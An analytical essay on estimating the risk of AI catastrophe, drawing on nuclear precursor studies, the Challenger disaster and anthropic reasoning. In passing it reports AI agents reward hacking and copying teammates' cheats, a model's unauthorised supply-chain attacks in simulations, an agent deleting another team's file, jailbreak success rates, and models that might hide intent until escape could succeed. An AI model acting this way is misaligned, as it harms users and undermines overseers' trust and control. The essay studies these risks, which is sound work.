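The evidence so far doesn't fit a system that hides its intentions with perfect patience, because such a system would have avoided the misbehaviour already seen. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's 19 published cases also include agents that broke rules when they had no chance of gaining anything like world domination.

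But companies train their models not to repeat the misbehaviour they find. If a type of misbehaviour then disappears, the training may have removed the tendency, or it may have taught the model to avoid detection. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to disclose whether their training has put pressure on models to appear safer than they are.

### Why the hazard might fall instead

People often make a technology safer as they gain experience with it. Wheatley and colleagues found, for example, that costly nuclear accidents became rarer per reactor after Chernobyl. AI could follow the same path. Its developers can also run a model through millions of tests before releasing it and correct a fault everywhere at once, which nuclear engineers could not do.

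Gan's equation allows for this through safety knowledge. In the numerical example, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, so a year removes about 64 per cent. Suppose growing capability would double the hazard every year without safety research. With research this productive, the hazard would instead halve about every two years. If that had been happening since 2022, the four quiet years would count as 8.5 years at today's rate, and the upper limit on today's rate would be 0.35 a year instead of 0.75.

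Whether the danger is rising or falling therefore depends on which of two rates is faster, and nobody has measured either. Gan got the 8.3 per cent by fitting the model to another figure from the AI Futures Project's example, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe under strict regulation. Without such regulation, the hazard in Gan's example still rises about 250-fold over the takeoff period. But this isn't evidence that danger outpaces learning, because Gan chose the underlying hazard to produce that rise after allowing for safety research.

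Safeguards provide more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that use tricks to obtain forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold in one generation, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

We can roughly combine this with the capability results by multiplying the share of requests that get through by the chance that the model then succeeds. For Irregular's hard challenges, the product falls from about 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model would be less dangerous despite being far more capable. For the easy challenges, the product barely changes, because success rose from 14 to 63 per cent. For a network like Zero Energy, it rises from zero to 8.5 per cent. Safeguards can more than offset a gradual gain in capability, but they can't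 offset a new ability that no earlier model had.

These figures assume one request per attacker. With ten independent attempts, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards at least once, and an over 99 per cent chance of getting past GPT-5.6 Sol's. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and companies can ban an account after the first few. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk.

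Gradual deployment also helps. Suppose a new model has a fault that causes serious harm to one user in a million each day. If the company gives the model to 100,000 people for a month, the expected number of cases is three, and the chance of at least one is 95 per cent. Releasing it to a billion people at once would lead to 1,000 cases a day. OpenAI now tests a model's alignment before any release, and the results can block even internal use. That matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

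Defenders can use AI as well, as Gyges argues, and the evidence up to September 2026 broadly supported him. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, while nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. AI can search a program for flaws before criminals do, and once the maker has fixed a flaw, criminals can no longer use it against anyone who installs the patch.

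The headline of Martin's article comes from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who takes the opposite view. Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks will probably increase. His forecast is compatible with the figures, which covered only a few months. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

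Safeguards also work only while a company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In 2025 such models were six to ten months behind the best ones in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, and the gap later narrowed. If open-weight models matched GPT-6 Astra after a similar delay, its abilities would be available without safeguards by about the middle of 2027, though defenders would have had those months to prepare. The institute cautions that its results can't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

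People can learn only from failures they survive. Learning from failure should work well for fraud, faulty software and most hacking. It works much less well for a danger that gives no warning, and not at all if the first failure is permanent. That is why the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risks in advance. So the hazard of ordinary AI disasters could fall while the hazard of losing control of AI rises.

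### How could we tell?

Lesser incidents can show a trend long before there are any catastrophes to count. Suppose the rate of serious incidents either doubles or halves from one year to the next. An incident from those two years then has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the second year if the rate is doubling, and a one-third chance if it is halving. The likelihood ratio in favour of doubling is

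2^(incidents in the second year − incidents in the first)

If there are three incidents in the first year and seven in the second, the likelihood ratio in favour of a doubling rate is 16. Someone who began with even odds should then be 94 per cent sure that the rate is doubling.

This works only if people detect the same share of incidents in both years, which is unlikely while companies are extending their monitoring. The trend in incidents also has to match the trend in catastrophes, which is far from certain.

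Repeating a fixed test on each new model avoids the problem of detection. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years, so it could produce a long series of such results. Its finding about supply-chain attacks is a start and suggests that the danger is rising, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour by one company's models.

For misuse, the most useful series would show how often attacks succeed with the safeguards on and a security team defending the network. If that rate fell from one generation of models to the next while success without safeguards rose, protection would be improving faster than the models' ability to attack. Such tests need many runs, because twelve failed attacks in a row would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 22 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run,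 the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes according to Constantin, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 for each model, which a government or a large AI company could easily afford.

Data from outside the laboratory would show whether defenders are keeping up. If AI is helping them more than it helps attackers, the time it takes to patch a flaw after its discovery should shrink faster than the time attackers need to exploit it, and a smaller share of attempted attacks should succeed. The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Whether those attacks happen by then is a cruder test.

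Expert opinion can fill some of the gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked how likely various disasters would be under different scenarios for AI progress. Comparing one person's answers across the scenarios shows how steeply that person thinks danger rises with capability. This doesn't show whether the person is right, but it turns a disagreement about whether AI is getting more dangerous into numbers that we can check against later evidence.

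## What can near misses and small incidents add?

When catastrophes are too rare to count, we can count precursors, the lesser events that complete part of the path to one. At a nuclear plant, losing power from the grid is a precursor, because the reactor needs electricity for cooling and its core could melt if the backup generators also failed. The basic equation is

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

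If a nuclear plant loses grid power once every ten years and each loss has a one-in-1,000 chance of damaging the core, core damage should happen about once every 10,000 years. Nobody can measure such a rate by waiting, but engineers can count power cuts and test the backup generators.

### Near misses at American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor programme since 1979. Its first results covered 1969 to 1979. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 plant reports of unusual events, reviewed 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors. For each precursor, they drew an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and estimated the chance of severe core damage.

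Adding up each near miss's chance of becoming an accident, then dividing by the years of operation, gives an estimated accident rate. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years and have ten near misses that each had a 5 per cent chance of core damage and 100 that each had a 0.1 per cent chance. The chances add up to 0.6, so the estimated rate is 0.6 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, even though no core was damaged.

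Minarick and Kukielka estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. About half of that estimate came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did damage the core. According to the preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

The nuclear industry thought the study's estimate was much too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) summarised the reaction for colleagues at the NRC. A review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded the study had overestimated the rate by a factor of thirty. Part of the gap arose because the institute was answering a different question. It included years of operation into 1982 but no precursors from after 1979, and it assumed that repairs made since the accidents would work. It also thought the study gave operators too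 little credit for improvising. After this and other reviews, the study's contractors lowered their range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5.

When forecasting, it is reasonable to give credit for repairs, but it is easy to give too much. If we delete each accident from the record once engineers have fixed its cause, we will always be left with a clean record, even though the next accident may have a different cause.

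The study's method also had a bias in the other direction, towards overstating the danger. It counted Three Mile Island as a full accident and every near miss at its estimated chance of becoming one. If 20 precursors each have a 5 per cent chance of becoming an accident, then on average one of them does. The method would count that one as 1 and the other 19 as 0.05 each, for a total of 1.95, which is almost twice the correct figure.

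*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives a single figure for each of two early periods. The rate fell fourteenfold, from 2.3 cases per 1,000 reactor-years in 1969–1979 to 0.16 in 1980–1981, even though precursors rose from about 15 a year to 29. The later events were less dangerous, which Sattison attributes to more reliable equipment, extra protection and fewer failures that affected several systems together. Someone who only counted incidents would have concluded that the danger was growing. Sattison also warns against reading trends from the later reports, because the NRC kept changing its models and its criteria for a precursor.

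No American power reactor has had severe core damage since Three Mile Island, over more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the low end of Minarick and Kukielka's estimate, we would expect about seven cases in that time, with about a one in 1,000 chance of none. At the 1980–1981 rate, the chance of none was about 53 per cent. The record therefore rules out the original rate having continued. On its own, it doesn't show whether the study's estimate was too high or the industry reduced the danger, but the fall in the precursor estimates suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

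A few events account for most of the risk. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing core damage, and three had more than a 10 per cent chance. If core damage at Three Mile Island is counted as certain, those three make up about two thirds or more of the total risk. Risk was still concentrated in a few events from 2015 to 2024. For that period, Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period, and two of them account for about 65 per cent of the risk. Hunter finds no significant trend in these most dangerous precursors, but a test on two events was very unlikely to detect one.

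It is hard to estimate how close each event came to disaster. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) compared the NRC's estimates with the industry's for the ten most serious events in the original study. The industry's averaged 12 per cent of the NRC's, and less than 1 per cent for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. For ten serious safety violations after 2000, the average was 13 per cent. Some gap is likely because the events were chosen for their high NRC ratings, and any NRC errors on such events would tend to be overestimates. But the industry's estimate was never higher than the NRC's, and the gap had barely narrowed despite decades of improvement in models and data.

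### Resilience or luck?

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and turned off the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators made the same mistake, but that reactor had been running at nearly full power.

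Before the second accident, people could have read the first as proof that operators can correct their mistakes or as a warning that they had been lucky. Both readings can be reasonable, because a near miss is evidence about both parts of the precursor equation. It should raise an estimate of how often precursors happen and, because this one did not become a disaster, lower an estimate of the chance of escalation. Which effect is larger depends on what someone believed beforehand.

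Take two people who have no idea how likely a precursor is to become a disaster, so that both start at 50 per cent. By Laplace's rule of succession, one near miss lowers this to one in three. They then watch for a year and see one near miss:

| Prior opinion about precursors | Precursors per year, before and after | Disasters per year, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One a decade, some confidence | 0.1, then 0.18 | 0.05, then 0.06 |
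| Two a year, more confidence | 2, then 1.9 | 1, then 0.64 |

Someone who is surprised by a near miss may become more worried, while someone who expected near misses may learn mainly that they don't always end badly. Such differences in expectations can also lead people to disagree about whether an AI incident is alarming or reassuring.

People also mistake a lucky outcome for a sign of good judgement. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, succeeded only by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one who failed.

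In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm. Everyone received the same odds of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Since they already knew the odds, the earlier storms should have changed little, unless they doubted those odds.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. People who heard only that a house had escaped damage in past hurricanes became less inclined to protect themselves. Adding a detail that showed how easily things could have gone wrong, such as a tree that narrowly missed the house, made people more inclined to do so. These choices were mostly hypothetical, so we can't infer from them how much a near miss changes decisions at an AI company. But the findings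 suggest that an incident report should describe what prevented worse harm, as well as the harm itself.

### Survival is not a safety margin

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets that was supposed to be sealed by rubber rings. Such rings had eroded on earlier flights without causing an accident. On one of those flights, a ring had eroded to a depth of a third of its radius, and a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. According to the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report, managers concluded from this that they had a safety factor of three.

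Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied, so nobody knew how deep it might go next time. If half of all eroded rings lost at least a third of their radius, half of those lost at least two thirds, and half of those lost all of it, then one eroded ring in eight would burn through despite the supposed margin.

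The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster couldn't justify NASA managers' confidence. Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. At 95 per cent confidence, 24 safe flights ruled out only a chance of loss above 12 per cent per flight. Challenger's last launch was also much colder than any before it, and cold made the booster rockets' O-rings seal less well. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

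The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept such faults. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI and also draws on other disasters. According to the paper, Boeing told regulators that new software for the 737 MAX was safe because a similar system had worked well in a military tanker. The two systems differed in important ways, so the tanker's good record was weak evidence that the airliner's software was safe.

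### What 19 AI incidents can tell us

None of the 19 cases that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October 2026 led to a catastrophe. If the cases were independent and each had the same chance q of leading to one, the chance that none did is (1 − q)^19, which falls to 5 per cent when q is 14.6 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out only a chance of escalation above about 15 per cent per incident.

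Counting incidents, like counting uses, doesn't lower the overall limit on catastrophes. With 19 incidents and a limit of 14.6 per cent per incident, the overall limit is about 2.8 catastrophes. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. If none of these became a catastrophe, the limit per incident falls to 0.08 per cent, but the overall limit is still about three catastrophes. Incident records can lower the overall limit only if we have separate evidence about how likely incidents are to escalate. Nuclear engineers get such evidence by testing pumps and generators.

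The 15 per cent limit per incident is too low because the 19 cases were not independent. They involved one company's models, which share training methods and often the same test environments. If the cases came from five underlying faults, there were only five independent trials, and the limit rises to 45 per cent.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. The agents could pass their tasks by *reward hacking*, or cheating to satisfy an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If real incidents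 spread like this, they will come in bursts, and a quiet month will be weaker evidence about the next month.

The cases also weren't equally dangerous. An agent that spends a little cryptocurrency is much further from killing 1,000 people than one that breaks into computer systems. If only two of the 19 could have become catastrophes, the limit for each of those two is 78 per cent, and the average over all 19 is at most about 8 per cent. Unequal danger therefore makes the 15 per cent figure too high as a limit for the average incident and far too low for the most dangerous ones. If agents are gaining access to more important systems, the most dangerous incidents will make up a growing share of cases and so matter more.

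A better approach would be to ask of each incident what else would have had to go wrong. For a break-in, the agent might have had to reach a system that lives depended on, do something harmful there, and continue until it was too late to stop. If each step had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1 per cent. But if a single cause, such as a failure of the company's monitoring, led to all three in one case out of 50, the chance would be about 2.1 per cent, 21 times as high. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply small probabilities, as in the first calculation, and then ignore the result because it is so small.

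Sattison explains that the law requires nuclear plants to report such events, that inspectors work permanently at every plant, and that compliance is almost complete. AI researchers lack the nearly complete reports that this gives the NRC's analysts. If AI companies disclose only some incidents, the missing ones could include the few that account for most of the risk.

### Does cheating in tests predict harm?

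Tests can provide many more observations than disclosed incidents, and they can put every model under the same conditions. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8 per cent. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

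Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the reason for treating such results as a warning in the title. The idea is plausible, because a model that ignores limits when little is at stake may also do so when a lot is. But several quantities separate the test result from a catastrophe rate:

catastrophes per year = tasks per year × share that offer a chance to do catastrophic harm × chance that the agent takes it × chance that nobody stops it in time

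Gray Swan measures something like the third quantity, for tasks where the possible harm is small. Suppose agents carry out a billion tasks a year and cheat in 0.8 per cent of them, or eight million. If catastrophes happen at no more than 0.75 a year, at most one cheat in about 11 million leads to one. The true share could be a thousand times smaller, an uncertainty much larger than the nearly 80-fold difference between the best and worst models in the test. So the ranking can help a company choose a model for a given job, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

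The damage that cheating does and the difficulty of detecting it may also change while the measured cheating rate stays the same. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the AI Security Institute that more capable models could do more damage even if they cheat no more often. They could also find cheats that are harder to detect. The institute already describes the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds, because the AI model it uses to look for cheating may miss some.

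Some apparent cheating also comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess on a computer that also had a chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never said so. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that excluded such help, Astra didn't use the program in any of five attempts. The behaviour therefore looks more like a convenient reading of an ambiguous rule than defiance. This is only partly reassuring, because people often give ambiguous instructions.

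Some tests measure a step closer to catastrophe. Gray Swan also reports that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons succeeds 2.9 per cent of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who gets past the safeguards still has to make and release the weapon, but it is much easier to describe how this could lead to mass deaths than how a deleted file could.

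Test results, like the declining levels of conscription and military spending that Pinker cited for war, can change long before a rare disaster happens. To learn how much they predict, researchers could compare models' cheating rates in tests with their real incidents per million tasks. If models that cheated ten times as often also caused about ten times as many incidents, the tests would be a good guide to ordinary incidents, though still not to catastrophes.

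### Would a catastrophe announce itself?

If disaster severities follow a single power law, smaller disasters usually come before larger ones. With a tail index of 1, the first disaster to kill more than 100 people has a 10 per cent chance of killing more than 1,000. With an index of 0.5, which means a heavier tail, the chance is 32 per cent, so a smaller disaster is less likely to come first as a warning.

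If the sizes of AI disasters follow a power law, the absence of medium-sized ones helps limit the estimated rate of catastrophes. No known accident, crime or loss of control involving AI has killed 100 people since ChatGPT's release. If the hazard has been constant, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 such events a year. With a tail index of 1, the limit for catastrophes is then 0.075 a year, ten times lower than the limit from counting catastrophes alone. With an index of 0.5, it is 0.24. These lower limits depend entirely on the assumption that small and large disasters come from the same process.

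Trends in small events can be informative for the same reason. Sornette and colleagues found that nuclear incidents became about 70 per cent less frequent after Chernobyl, while the distribution of their costs did not change significantly. If the distribution really stayed the same, very costly accidents also became about 70 per cent less frequent. If the tail grew heavier instead, as Wheatley and colleagues found, the largest accidents declined less than smaller ones.

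Fraud fits this picture well. A criminal can steal $1,000 or $1 million with similar tools, and the proceeds of one fraud can fund a larger one, so we should expect many medium-sized losses before an enormous one. Cyberattacks are similar in most respects, since a group that could shut down a national power grid could probably shut down a single factory. But the warning may be short, since models went from failing completely on the Zero Energy simulation to succeeding in a single generation. A shared weakness could also let an attacker hit thousands of targets at once without any smaller attack beforehand.

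Infectious disease has a natural threshold at R = 1, where R is the average number of people each infected person infects. Below it, an outbreak that starts with one person averages 1/(1 − R) cases, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Above it, the disease can keep spreading until immunity or countermeasures stop it. Someone who used AI to make a virus slightly more contagious could therefore move from outbreaks of about ten people to a pandemic, with little in between. Failed attempts might provide a warning, but only if somebody discovered them and recognised that AI had played a part.

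Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters like Challenger and Chernobyl were not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act. This is a good reason to investigate warnings, but investigators who start from a disaster will nearly always find some. Most of the 63,005 events that the NRC evaluated led to nothing serious. To know how much a warning should worry us, we also need to count similar warnings that were not followed by disaster.

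Loss of control over AI could come with or without warnings. Careless models would probably make clumsy attempts to escape human control, which people could notice and study. A model that waited until it expected to succeed would make fewer attempts, and people might mistake the ones they caught for ordinary software faults. For both loss of control and engineered pandemics, the clearest early evidence may come from a laboratory test or a police investigation, before anyone is hurt.

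## Does our own survival bias the record?

If AI had killed everyone in 2024, nobody would be alive to count the years since ChatGPT's release. Anyone who counts them will therefore find no extinction, whether the danger was large or small. Some researchers have concluded that our survival is little or no evidence of how likely extinction was.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, made this argument about cosmic disasters. They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planets are rarely destroyed. Even if the average region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, anyone able to study the question would live on a planet that had been extraordinarily lucky, and their record would look like ours.

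### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned the idea into a formula. "Anthropic" refers here to the conditions that observers need in order to exist, and the shadow is the set of past events that nobody could have survived to observe. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as the eruption of a supervolcano has a probability P of happening in some past period. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that people exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

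PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

Their example sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Half of them have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those 500. People also live on the 500 planets without an eruption. So 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to wipe out humanity, we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They thought the bias could affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. They suggested looking for evidence that does not depend on our survival, such as telescope surveys of asteroids.

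### Why survival still counts

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the factor of 5.5 is no reason to adjust our estimates. The formula takes P as known and gives the record that survivors should expect to find, but we know the record and want to estimate P. People were less likely to survive if P was high, so their survival is evidence that P was low.

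Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, people are still alive and find exactly one eruption in their past:

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for the lower chance |
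| Exactly one eruption, given that people survive | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for the higher chance |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for the lower chance |

If we take survival for granted before comparing the hypotheses, we use only the middle row and lean towards the higher chance. But we get odds of 72 to 1 for the lower chance if we count survival as part of the evidence, the same odds that one head in eleven coin tosses would give between those two chances of heads. The two effects of survival cancel out, so the observed frequency is as good a guide to the true chance as it would be for a coin.

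The disagreement is greater when the event would certainly kill everyone. Jessica Taylor's essay *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* supposes that the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Survival had a probability of 1 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so it favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. Someone who began with even odds should now give the higher risk a probability of 1.1 per cent. But if we assume from the start that we exist after the Cold War, survival is certain in both cases and the probability of the higher risk stays at 50 per cent.

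We have a strong practical reason to count survival as evidence. Suppose that water from one well kills 99 per cent of those who drink it and water from another kills 1 per cent. Someone who drinks from one at random and survives could never have observed their own death. They would still be foolish to switch wells, because their survival is evidence that they drank from the safer one.

Survivorship bias is a real problem in other settings, and Thomas gives an example to show the difference. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. That shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet and all ten had reached 100, the result would be impressive.

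To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian whose planet is in no danger, studying the history of Earth. She could have found Earth dead, so the survival of its people is clearly evidence for her that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know all the same facts about its history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but that has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate as Jill.

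### Which observers to count

Thomas's reply also depends on assuming that people should normally match their expectations to the chances they know. If a coin is fair, they should give heads a 50 per cent probability, even if the result will affect how many people ever live. Thomas had developed a version of this principle in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). Some philosophers start instead from a rule about which observer a person should expect to be.

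Two such rules are common. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they also count their own existence as evidence for a world with more people in it. Taylor shows that both rules give odds of 90 to 1 in favor of the lower risk in the Cold War example, so one can reject the shadow without choosing between the rules.

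Defending the shadow takes a more unusual assumption. Suppose the universe contains 1,000 planets that each go through a cold war, and that the risk of extinction is either 99 per cent on all of them or 10 per cent on all of them. Ten planets survive in the first case and 900 in the second. Suppose also that each planet has as many people before its war as it has afterwards if it survives. The evidence from living after a cold war then depends on whom we count:

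- If we consider only people who live after a cold war, all of them see a war that their planet survived, so the evidence favours neither risk.
- If we apply the self-sampling assumption to everyone, 10 people in 1,010 live after a war at the higher risk and 900 in 1,900 at the lower one. The odds are about 48 to 1 for the lower risk.
- The self-indication assumption gives 90 to 1 again.

The shadow keeps its full effect only if we leave out everyone who lived before the wars. It is hard to justify that choice, or to say which people on another planet have reached the same stage of history as us. *Against Self-Location* (2024) objects more broadly that science cannot use beliefs purely about which observer one is as ordinary probabilities, because they are not objective enough. If that is right, an argument that depends on choosing the right group of observers should not carry much weight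 in a risk estimate.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends a weaker version of the anthropic shadow. In one example, life has a 1 per cent chance of surviving on each of 10,000 dangerous planets and is certain to survive on ten safe ones. That leaves about 100 dangerous planets with life and ten safe ones, so an observer probably lives on a dangerous planet where life happened to survive. This is correct, but survival still counts as evidence of safety, because it cuts the odds of being on a dangerous planet from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1. The example shows that a strong prior reason to expect danger can outweigh that evidence. Turchin also accepts that the number of observers is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as a universe in which space is sterilised every 10,000 years.

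### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

The longest record of human survival concerns natural dangers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. From this, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. If the rate had been constant at one in 14,000, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been 10 per cent. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the rate is probably below one in 870,000 a year.

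They also tested whether observer selection could have distorted this result. Only a species with something like writing or science can study its own past, and developing it takes time. In one of their four models of that delay, the ability arises by chance at a constant rate, and even if that rate is extremely low, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. This is because if species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than our 200,000.

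The limits fail only if science almost never arises early. If it always took 195,000 years, every species that studied its past would find a long record, however dangerous its world had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed delay implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The extinction rates of other mammals, which don't depend on our survival, are also consistent with the limits.

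Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary, because surviving a long delay is evidence of a low extinction rate, even if the delay was unavoidable. So both sides accept roughly the same limits, for different reasons.

Those limits do not apply to AI, because they cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. We can't infer the risk from AI from our ancestors' survival of volcanoes and asteroids, because they never faced AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate how a newer danger can exceed the limits. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction, even his lower figure implies an extinction risk of about one in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risks.

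A natural record can tell us about a new technology if nature already does the same thing. Cosmic rays, for example, constantly cause collisions similar to the ones in particle accelerators that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated that natural cosmic catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years, based on how late Earth formed in the history of the universe. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most about one in a trillion. Advanced AI has no natural counterpart with a long record, and Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not generally cover disasters that new technologies make possible.

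### Most AI disasters would leave witnesses

Survivorship bias completely hides only events that leave nobody to observe them. An AI disaster that killed 1,000 people, or a million, would leave about eight billion witnesses, so the absence of one since 2022 is ordinary evidence about the risk of such disasters. Even for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, correcting for the chance of having died in it would raise the estimated risk by at most 11 per cent. People could also survive a permanent loss of control over AI, though they might not recognise what had happened.

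Many dangers that could cause extinction would usually leave survivors. Taylor's essay credits Michael Vassar with the point that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so people in a very dangerous world should expect to find nuclear wars in their history. The same reasoning applies to pandemics. Suppose that one in ten catastrophic pandemics made with AI would kill everyone. Four years without a catastrophic pandemic made with AI put an upper limit of 0.75 a year on the rate of survivable ones. That limits the rate of all such pandemics to 0.83 a year, even if we accept the anthropic shadow argument in full.

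The dispute matters more for an AI disaster that would certainly kill everyone. But four years is such a short time that it makes little difference unless the danger was enormous. Suppose someone began with even odds on two constant rates of extinction:

| Extinction rates compared (per year) | Average rate now if survival counts | Average rate now if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.50 |
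| 0.1 and 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |

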